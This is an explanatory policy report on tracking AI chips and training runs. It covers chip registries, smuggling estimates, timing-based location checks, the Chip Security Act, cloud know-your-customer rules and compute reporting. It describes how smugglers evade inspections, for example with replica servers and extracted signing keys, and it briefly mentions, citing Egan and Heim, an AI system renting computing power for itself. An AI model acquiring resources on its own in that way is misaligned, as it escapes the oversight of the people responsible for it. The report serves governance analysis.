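# Tracking AI chips and training runs: would it help in a pause, a race or a treaty?

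## How would a chip registry work, and would it catch smuggled chips?

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on many thousands of specialised chips, so a government that wants to know who can build such models could start by tracking the chips. A chip registry is a record of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is, with a new entry every time the chip changes hands. The United States keeps no such record. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls, the rules that require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. It holds licence applications and export filings, which give quantities and buyers. But these filings only give total shipments over time, as Avellar and Grunewald point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). They don't show which chips are in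 a given building today.

### From factory to scrap

An Nvidia chip's registry entry would begin when the chip leaves the production line, and would list its serial number, its model and Nvidia as the first owner. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a registration scheme in 2024, thought this would be the easy part. Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so a government would need the cooperation of two or three companies. Most other designers keep their AI chips and rent out computing time, so those chips would need very few entries.

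Sales are harder to track. Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and some from a reseller who bought from a distributor. There are only a few major distributors, but there are many resellers around the world, most of them small. To keep the registry accurate, every seller in the chain has to report the serial numbers, the buyer, the delivery address and the date, and every buyer has to confirm what arrived. An auditor can then investigate sales where the two reports disagree or one is missing.

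The auditor would rely largely on existing trade documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest drawing a random sample of chips and comparing the licence, purchase order, invoice and buyer's statement of intended use with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill and the warehouse's receiving log. They rate the effectiveness of this check as low because people forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They would use it mainly to confirm that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

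American law still applies in principle to a chip that a foreign reseller owns. BIS can fine the reseller, and the Justice Department can seek extradition. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a later diversion unless they had "knowledge" of it, which BIS interprets to include ignoring red flags. BIS cannot easily inspect the reseller's books, because that requires a foreign government's help. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale to each other. It thought the United States could require such reports only by drastically expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to goods outside the country, and by threatening to cut off firms that refuse. It expected allies to object.

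The chain ends at the data center that holds the chips. BIS already requires one class of foreign operator, its "validated end users", to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A registry would extend that duty to all operators. Inspectors would then visit, pick chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the log.

An American indictment from 2026 shows how such a visit can go wrong. Prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that had manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the people they meet and test whether the machines run. They also propose a cheaper check, not yet used for export control, in which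 the inspector names a chip and the operator has to send it back at short notice.

The same method would help with the last entry, which records that a chip was scrapped. Operators replace chips that fail. If owners could close an entry just by declaring a chip dead, smugglers would falsely report the chips they had smuggled as dead. The registry would therefore need owners to hand over the dead chip or have a witness confirm its destruction.

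All this work requires staff. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even the full sum would leave the bureau short. They therefore propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking, though no such accreditation exists yet.

### How many chips there are, and who has them

Researchers count the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their speed. One of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about two and a half. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group's report on smuggling, equates 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Keeping records on that scale is manageable, since large countries keep vehicle registers with more entries.

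Concentrated ownership also makes chips easier to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. A government could get most of a first count from the five companies, which keep their own inventories and have little reason to smuggle.

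Smuggled chips would come from the remaining 29%, which are harder to track because nobody logged them at the factory for this purpose and some have passed through several owners. A government could order everyone to declare the chips they hold by a certain date. Honest operators would comply, but someone holding diverted chips would leave them out, and without a factory record of each chip, the government would have no list to check the declarations against. The best substitute is the makers' own sales records, which can at least show how many chips went to whom.

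A check of roughly this kind has already found a gap of about 50,000 chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. This doesn't prove that any of the missing chips went to China, and Epoch's own model allows for anything from none to all. But a registry would make such comparisons routine for every buyer, not only one that had attracted journalists' attention.

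### Checking a location by timing

Inspectors can visit only so many buildings, so most proposals add a remote check. This usually means timing the chip's replies, a method that later papers trace to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Satellite navigation is unsuitable because, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, its signals often fail to get through data center walls, and an owner can fake them.

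It works like this. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a message that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature and notes the time the exchange took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* from the server has a ceiling:

$$d \le \frac{v \cdot t}{2}$$

Here *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the signal's speed, which is about 300 km per millisecond for light in empty space. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km. Light travels only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the limit falls to 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, because part of the route might be a radio link.

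Delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Congested networks, detours and slow equipment all add time, as does an owner who delays the reply on purpose. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from a chip that is near or far.

To enforce export controls, it is often enough to show that a chip is not in a prohibited country. Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 km from Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is harder because it is only roughly 150 km from the Chinese border. A chip there would have to reply in under a millisecond, which requires a server very close to it. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing another outlet,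 reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centers apart, but it is usually enough to tell Malaysia from China.

However, slow networks can spoil the result. The LessWrong post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a September 2024 test that timed replies from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud servers to a home in British Columbia. Microsoft's replies were so slow that the computed range stretched across the Pacific, although the post's formula doubles the range by using the full round-trip time instead of half. Landmarks need to be close to the chips and well connected, or honest owners will keep failing the test.

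The signing and timing steps have worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a more telling experiment. It measured round-trip times between a rented cloud machine and servers at published positions around the world, then checked which of 12 candidate sites fitted the measurements. The true site did, but so did 2 of the 11 false ones. One of the 169 servers that responded had a reply time that was physically impossible for its listed position, evidently because the listing was wrong, so a verifier has to be sure where its own reference servers are.

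A more sophisticated way to cheat is to forge the chip's signature. An owner could extract the chip's secret key, put it into another device in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. The device would answer promptly and correctly, so the check would pass. Tee and Happel note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, and that laboratory tools such as focused ion beams could extract the keys.

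Their remedy is to identify each chip by tiny manufacturing flaws that differ from chip to chip and cannot be transferred to another chip. Tee and Happel wrote a program in which a chip's many processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it depends on the chip. The verifier supplies a number, called the seed, that changes the race each time, so a recorded answer cannot be reused later. They ran the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips with 2 seeds and 10 repetitions of each, for a total of 480 runs. With 8 runs per chip and seed on file, a single new run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two new runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

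This result is promising, but telling 24 chips apart is weak evidence that the method could distinguish millions. The two researchers have not yet tested whether a fingerprint survives transport, heat or age. Timing is also a problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a variation of just 1% is 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the fact that a chip is more than 4,000 km away. A cheat could hide a similar distance by making the program run slightly faster. The researchers list steady timing as a requirement, but their experiment tested identity, not location. The scheme also needs a fingerprint taken before sale, which is a difficulty for chips already in use.

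Timing also can't locate a chip while it sits in a crate or a warehouse without power. A registry would have to rely on shipping papers for that period, which is when a smuggler would reroute the goods. A chip that has reached China will stop responding to the check. The government will then know the chip's serial number and which company it was last sold to, but not where it is.

### How many chips get through

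Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. At the top of the range, China would have obtained more computing power by smuggling than by legal imports and domestic production combined. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad.

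Epoch's estimate rests on two sets of evidence. The first covers chips leaving the legitimate supply chain. Epoch collected allegations from indictments and the press for 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for claims that may be false or overstated, then scaled them up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second covers the market inside China, where selling such chips is not illegal and dealers advertise. Reporters had counted dozens of dealers, and a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in July 2024 found more than 70. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for the chips each sells in a year, then added something for buyers who bypass dealers. This gave about 700,000.

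The two methods give similar estimates, which is somewhat reassuring, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on the same few newspapers, and five cases appear in both sets, though these are small. Epoch averages the two distributions, which gives a narrower range than either has alone. This is reasonable if their errors are unrelated, but if reporters have misjudged the whole trade, both estimates are wrong in the same direction and the range is too narrow.

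Allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's count, and no court has yet ruled on most of that total. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say a front company bought $2.5 billion in servers, but they explicitly place only $510 million worth of them in China.

The least well-supported number in Epoch's estimate is the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch's middle guess is 25%, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote. Lowering the share from 80% to 10% multiplies the estimate by eight, and Epoch acknowledges that the evidence cannot settle which share is right.

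Other estimates agree within their wide margins of error. The median estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) was around 140,000 chips for 2024, compared with Epoch's 169,000. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on the CNAS one. Trade statistics are stronger evidence because they come from a separate source. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch treats the gap as consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Even the low end of the range is hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents.

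A registry would probably have caught the large smuggling schemes. According to prosecutors, the front company in the Super Micro case could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. A registry that compared each buyer's holdings with the size of its buildings would have given early reason to investigate. The replica servers might have fooled an inspector reading stickers, but they didn't work, so they could not have answered a timed message. Megaspeed's shortfall would have shown up as thousands of registry entries with no matching chip.

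Some smugglers handle only a few chips. Epoch's list includes a college student with 6 and a merchant in Shenzhen with 60, and newspapers describe many sellers who move a few dozen a month. A registry could still flag each missing chip, but it could not supply the investigators, and with small buyers spread over many countries, most flags would lead to a company that no longer exists. Even in the large cases the chips would be gone, but the government would learn of the loss within weeks and could stop the next shipment to the same buyer. That matters because, on Epoch's figures, the trade tripled from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

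### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to ordering a version of this. The Chip Security Act would make exporters equip AI chips sent abroad with some means of showing that nobody has diverted them. The fullest recent text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Michigan congressman offered in June for the House version of the annual defence bill. Four kinds of "chip security mechanism" count under it:

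- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American-headquartered company, or another that the Commerce Department trusts, that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps secure control of them through repair and disposal;
- timed location checks through a landmark server;
- anything else that the department finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

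The department chooses among them, and its choice may vary by region and by company. So chips will not necessarily report their location under the Act, and an operator might satisfy it with an annual stocktaking. In the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, sensibly complains that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, and that a warned operator can move things beforehand. The Super Micro allegations suggest an example of what a warned operator might do.

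Commerce would have 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on which mechanisms it favours, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finalise them. Within two years of enactment, it would have to assess whether stronger mechanisms are worth having, and it would then have up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law this December, the basic duty would start by the end of 2027, and the stronger one might not start until the end of 2030.

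The Act's reporting provision is weaker than summaries suggest. The final rule "may include", but does not have to include, a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. The registry is also optional. Commerce may keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip, and may require designers, sellers and others in the supply chain to provide the information. If Commerce used neither option, the Act would still produce many checks, but the results would not be collected in one place.

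It also has gaps by design. It does not apply to chips in the United States, which hold about 72% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch's estimate. That hardly affects its use against smuggling from Malaysia, but it would make the record much less useful for wider purposes such as checking a treaty. The main duty applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so a chip already abroad that stays where it is with the same owner seems not to be covered. Commerce could still choose to verify such a chip under a separate power over products already exported.

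The Act was not law as of 4 December 2026. In July the Senate's managers put it and two other chip measures into their package of amendments to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the three measures, and that the last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott signalled his support for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political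 Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The leaders expected to release the joint text within days. Both chambers then have to pass it and the president has to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the odds are good, but the final wording may differ from the June text in any of the details above.

Chip companies have opposed the Act, arguing that tracking may not work, could open security holes and would cost them sales. The first objection now looks weak. Representative Bill Foster, who backs the Act, says Nvidia told him privately that the tracking requirements were technically doable, according to Newsroom America's summary of a November 2026 report in *MIT Technology Review*. His account isn't conclusive, because he has an interest in the matter and the conversation was private. Nvidia's actions are stronger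 evidence. On 30 November the company announced that it will require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

So far, that shows only that tracking is feasible for cooperative customers. The tool covers fewer chips than Megaspeed alone had imported. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what happens to a provider that declines. According to Voltgrid News, the tool's signed self-reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the older chips that make up much of the stock abroad would need some other check.

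The security worry is more serious. An attacker can try to use any channel that lets an outsider query a chip, and foreign buyers may suspect that Washington can also control a chip that reports to it. The June text partly addresses this. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geographic lock, a hardware change or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and a timed reply needs none of these. The text hardly addresses the separate risk created by the record itself. A file listing the location and user of every exported AI chip would be highly valuable to any intelligence service.

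The effect on sales is hard to measure. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that new licensing rules already impose extra compliance work on honest customers there, and that he could not yet say how much business his company would lose as a result. He said it would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. Buyers who don't want tracked chips have few alternatives, since the rule would bind every American designer equally and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Some of the lost sales would be ones the law is meant to prevent, because Nvidia earns as much on a server that ends up in Shenzhen as on one that stays in Johor. If foreign competition grows, the June text lets Commerce waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress and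 figures showing that foreign chips are available in sufficient volume.

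## What can cloud providers learn about who rents their AI chips?

A chip registry would list each chip's owner, but the owner is often not the company that uses the chip. Anthropic, for example, has trained its Claude models largely on chips that belong to Amazon and Google. A registry would correctly list those chips' addresses and owners, but a government would learn nothing from it about Anthropic. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to record each chip's current user too, but that record would soon be out of date because a cloud company can switch a chip from one customer to another in minutes.

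From October 2022, American law stopped Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips but still let them rent the same chips in a third country such as Malaysia, which they have done openly. The cloud provider is the only company sure to know about such a rental. Know-your-customer proposals would therefore require providers to find out who their customers are, and an American rule has required this for one group of customers since 19 November 2026.

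### What the bill shows

A provider knows a good deal about a large customer before the customer runs anything. An order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team, because the chips are scarce and the bill runs to tens of millions of dollars (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). The sales team learns who is buying, who is paying, which chips the customer wants and for how long, and how the provider should wire them together. The billing system then records every hour of use.

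Those hours give a ceiling on the customer's total compute *C*, the number of arithmetic operations its chips perform:

$$C \le N \cdot t \cdot p$$

Here *N* is the number of chips, *t* the rental time in seconds and *p* the top speed of one chip. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. A thousand of them rented for 30 days could do no more than about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The real figure is lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Not all of that compute goes into the finished model, either. Egan and Heim note that developers try things out and start again, so a project may use two to four times the compute of its final training run, in which the finished model learns from its data.

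The bill does not show what the chips were computing. Training a model and running one for millions of users can both occupy thousands of chips for months. Cloud contracts generally forbid the provider from looking at a customer's code or data, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make that technically impossible.

Network traffic could partly solve this problem. During training, chips constantly exchange results, whereas chips that answer users' questions can work in smaller, separate groups. A provider could compare the two patterns without reading any content, but Egan and Heim propose this as a research topic, not a working test. At best, a provider could report that a customer had used 5,000 tightly connected chips for three months in a way that looked like training, but it could not tell whether the model was meant for designing drugs or breaking into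 computers.

A cloud provider also cannot see what a customer rents from other providers, or who is using the chips if the customer rents them out to someone else.

### The first full proposal

Microsoft called for know-your-customer rules for AI in May 2023, and Egan and Heim proposed a full scheme later that year. Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold in total operations, at first about the amount used to train GPT-4. Only a handful of customers would have reached that threshold at the time. Each provider would keep a running total for every large customer, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold.

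Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and the identity of anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or otherwise controls it. The provider would check these against government registers, and ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer would sublet it. It would then compare the customer with the government's "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include an unclear source of money, close ties to a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider would report customers who matched the profile, keep records on the others, and refuse service where the law required it.

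Egan and Heim expected this to take little work, since most customers use far less or far more than the threshold and few would need checking. They also thought it better than a ban on renting to China. Unlike an exporter that has already shipped its chips, a provider can cut off a customer's access at any moment. In a footnote, they mention that it could also be used to make sure that whoever rents the chips is a real legal entity and not an AI system acquiring computing power for itself.

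The scheme doesn't cover companies such as Google and Meta when they train models on their own chips, because there is no customer to identify. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might keep similar records on their own use, but they leave the details for later. Another weakness is that providers have to take a customer's word for what a model is for, although they can check a company's directors against a public register.

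### What banks' experience suggests

Egan and Heim took the idea from banking. American banks have to identify their customers, find out who owns the companies that hold accounts, watch for unusual payments and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury.

The banks' record shows that such duties produce information only if someone enforces them. Between 1972 and 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reports rose sharply across the industry, as did attempts at evasion. Egan and Heim give no figure for how much money laundering the checks have prevented, and the number of reports filed does not measure it.

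Financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide, according to an industry estimate that Egan and Heim cite. The president's budget for 2024 had $229 million for FinCEN, the agency that receives the firms' reports, so their US spending was nearly 180 times that amount. Cloud providers should spend far less than banks under a high threshold, because a bank has to check everyone who opens an account. With a low threshold, or none, their costs would be closer to the banks'.

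Banks also found that customers split their transactions to stay below a reporting threshold. The law required a report on any customer who moved more than $10,000 in a day, so some spread their money over several days or several banks, and each bank saw only small sums. Congress made this splitting a crime in itself, but a bank still sees only what passes through its own accounts.

A cloud provider's running total has the same limit. If a developer divides its work among several providers, each sees only a modest customer, and none can add up the total. But splitting causes more problems for a developer than for a money launderer, since training works best on one large, closely connected group of chips. There are also few customers of this size, so a small government team could investigate many of them individually.

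The natural remedy is for providers to share information about their customers, but competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim are fairly hopeful, because the American competition authorities said in 2014 that companies could share information about cyber threats. Providers could also use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. But it only matches customers listed under the same identity, so it would miss someone who used a different shell company for each provider, unless the providers knew who owned the shells. Egan and Heim expected help from a federal rule that required companies to disclose their owners from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers will have to do more themselves to find out who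 owns their customers.

### The 2024 proposal and the case against it

The Commerce Department proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. The proposal drew on two executive orders, according to a summary by DWT, an American law firm. President Trump signed the first in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, and President Biden signed the second, on AI, in October 2023.

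Every American company that rents out servers, storage or networks would have had to verify its foreign customers and collect their names, addresses, sources of payment, telephone numbers, email addresses and the IP addresses they logged in from. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would have had the same duty. Commerce could not directly enforce it against them, so American providers would have had to police their own resellers and perhaps drop those that didn't comply.

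The proposal would separately have required providers to tell Commerce when they had "knowledge" that a foreign customer's deal could lead to training a large AI model that might help with malicious hacking. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to look. According to Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, the provider's report would have given the expected computing power, the start and end dates, and details of the customer's own cybersecurity, including past breaches. Providers know or can estimate the computing power and dates, but they would have relied on the customer for the cybersecurity details.

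Commerce meant to issue a final rule by the end of 2024, but the proposal seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* shows no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still lists the text as proposed. Neither tracker records a withdrawal. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports, but his own 2021 order still offered a basis for the identity checks.

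The objections to it would apply to any successor. One was that the identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have covered a small web host as well as Microsoft, although each company could fit its programme to its size and risks. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from a trade group of web hosts, data centers and domain registries, most of them small or medium-sized. A threshold like Egan and Heim's would almost completely resolve this objection, because a company without thousands of AI chips could not have a customer above the threshold.

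Privacy is harder to settle. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme uses only what the provider already knows from the order and the bill, and does not inspect code or data. That is true of the compute count, but less so of the questions about owners and purpose. Even billing records can be sensitive, since a competitor could learn a lot about a company's plans from the date and size of a training run. The provider already has this information, but a reporting rule would also give it to a government.

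For foreign customers, it would be a foreign government. Allison and Triolo describe a report in which French AI experts warned President Macron that the American plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The worry was reasonable, because three American companies then had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure, and the proposal would have let Washington order them to cut off a customer. Supporters could reply that only a few foreign companies could afford to train the largest models, and that most of those in friendly democracies had already agreed to share such details voluntarily. This answers the complaint about paperwork, but Washington would still be able to cut customers off.

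Allison and Triolo suggest a better arrangement, in which developers report to their own governments, the governments share selected facts under agreed rules, and the cloud provider only confirms that the customer has filed its report. A French company's plans would stay with the French government unless it chose to share them. This arrangement would take years to negotiate, and someone would still have to decide how to treat customers from countries that don't join.

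### The American rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since dealt with part of the problem through export controls. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it is binding while BIS collects comments. The rule is aimed at companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo, and in practice mainly at companies from China.

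The new BIS rule controls the chips rather than remote access itself, although some news summaries have described it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives a Chinese company a "significant" amount of computing power. BIS will judge applications case by case. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud falls outside export controls. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

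**The threshold.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or 15,824, and so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758$$

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 of the newer B200s. Running at 40% of their top speed, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule will cover many customers who are nowhere near training a leading model. Providers have to count the chips that a customer can use at once, however briefly it uses them, rather than add up operations over time as in Egan and Heim's scheme.

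**Linked data centers.** Chips in different buildings count together if a network lets the buildings share work and data as one system. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to work out whether theirs count as linked. The firm expects the counting method to be a main subject of the comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Because chips are counted by data center and not by customer, the count does little about a developer that rents from several unrelated providers, a weakness banks also ran into.

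The seller's duty depends on what the seller knows at the time of the sale. Sellers cannot avoid the duty by not asking, because BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly, including for indirect Chinese ownership or control. If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer only later, the duty passes to whoever owns or operates the data center, even if that company had no part in the original purchase. Many of these operators are outside the United States, so BIS will find them as hard to inspect as foreign resellers.

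**Headquarters.** A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The test therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group, but apparently not a company with Chinese founders and investors that is actually run from Singapore. The test is simpler to apply than a full study of ownership, but a company can move its headquarters while the same people stay in control. Egan and Heim's proposal would have required providers to look for those people too.

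A data center that was already supplying a Chinese company above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious because cloud companies need new chips to stay competitive, and enforcing it doesn't require a foreign court or police force.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS sees no comparable security threat in them. But a recommender and a language model can run on the same chips, and providers are not supposed to look at what their customers compute. The exemption therefore depends on what the customer runs, which is what providers are least able to check. Many will have little more than the customer's own statement to rely on.

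The rule has two larger gaps. First, a sale within the United States is not an export, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to be outside the rule, though the 2024 proposal would have covered it. Second, BIS will learn about customers mainly from licence applications, and a provider that concludes it has no large Chinese customers need not apply. The rule will therefore not produce a list of who is using the world's AI chips, or even just those outside the United States.

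### Lost business and slower releases

The rule already appears to be costing cloud companies a lot of business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion. This is an early count, and some of the delayed deals may go ahead once BIS grants licences. Part of the loss is also intended, since the rule is meant to stop providers from serving large Chinese developers.

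Nvidia had begun pressing the same companies before the rule appeared. It reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the complaint that this "will definitely hurt business". Nvidia's test is much looser than the government's, since a large provider could pass it while earning 40% of its revenue from Chinese developers, but would still need a licence for nearly all of that business.

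The loss could be serious for Chinese developers. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually brings out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. That forecast is for the worst case, since the rule leaves room for licences and for rentals below the threshold. The first deadline is still more than two months away, so nobody can yet show that the rule has delayed a release. Still, the expected doubling of the interval suggests that rented chips abroad have supplied a large part of Moonshot's computing power.

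Egan and Heim argued in 2023 against a blanket ban on such customers. They expected that American companies would lose market share and that China would concentrate on its own chips or find access elsewhere. SemiAnalysis now thinks that Chinese developers may move their training to China and only run finished models abroad. If so, the United States will have slowed them down but will also know less about them, because developers that train on Huawei chips in China don't leave billing records with a company that depends on American chips, as they do when they rent in Malaysia.

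That argument would be stronger if the US government had ever collected providers' billing records. The 2024 proposal would have given it reports on American providers' foreign customers, but the Commerce Department never finished it, and for four years no American agency had a regular way to find out how many restricted chips Chinese companies were renting. The new rule at least gives providers a reason to ask who is renting their chips. BIS could get more from the rule by requiring, as a condition of each licence, that the provider report every quarter how many chips the customer used and for how long. Providers already have those numbers in their billing systems.

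## What do reports of large training runs tell a government?

A cloud bill shows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what they computed. The customer knows, so several governments have told AI developers to report on their largest models. The developer declares that a model has passed, or will pass, a set amount of training compute. Depending on the law, it also has to describe the model's intended uses, its safety tests and any serious accidents.

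### Estimating the size of a run

Two facts about a language model are enough for a rough estimate of its training compute *C*:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the numbers in the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

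Meta published both figures for its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

This matches the total that Meta gives. It is nearly four times 10^25, the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", but 38% of 10^26, the threshold in California's law and in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

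"Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, does this. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

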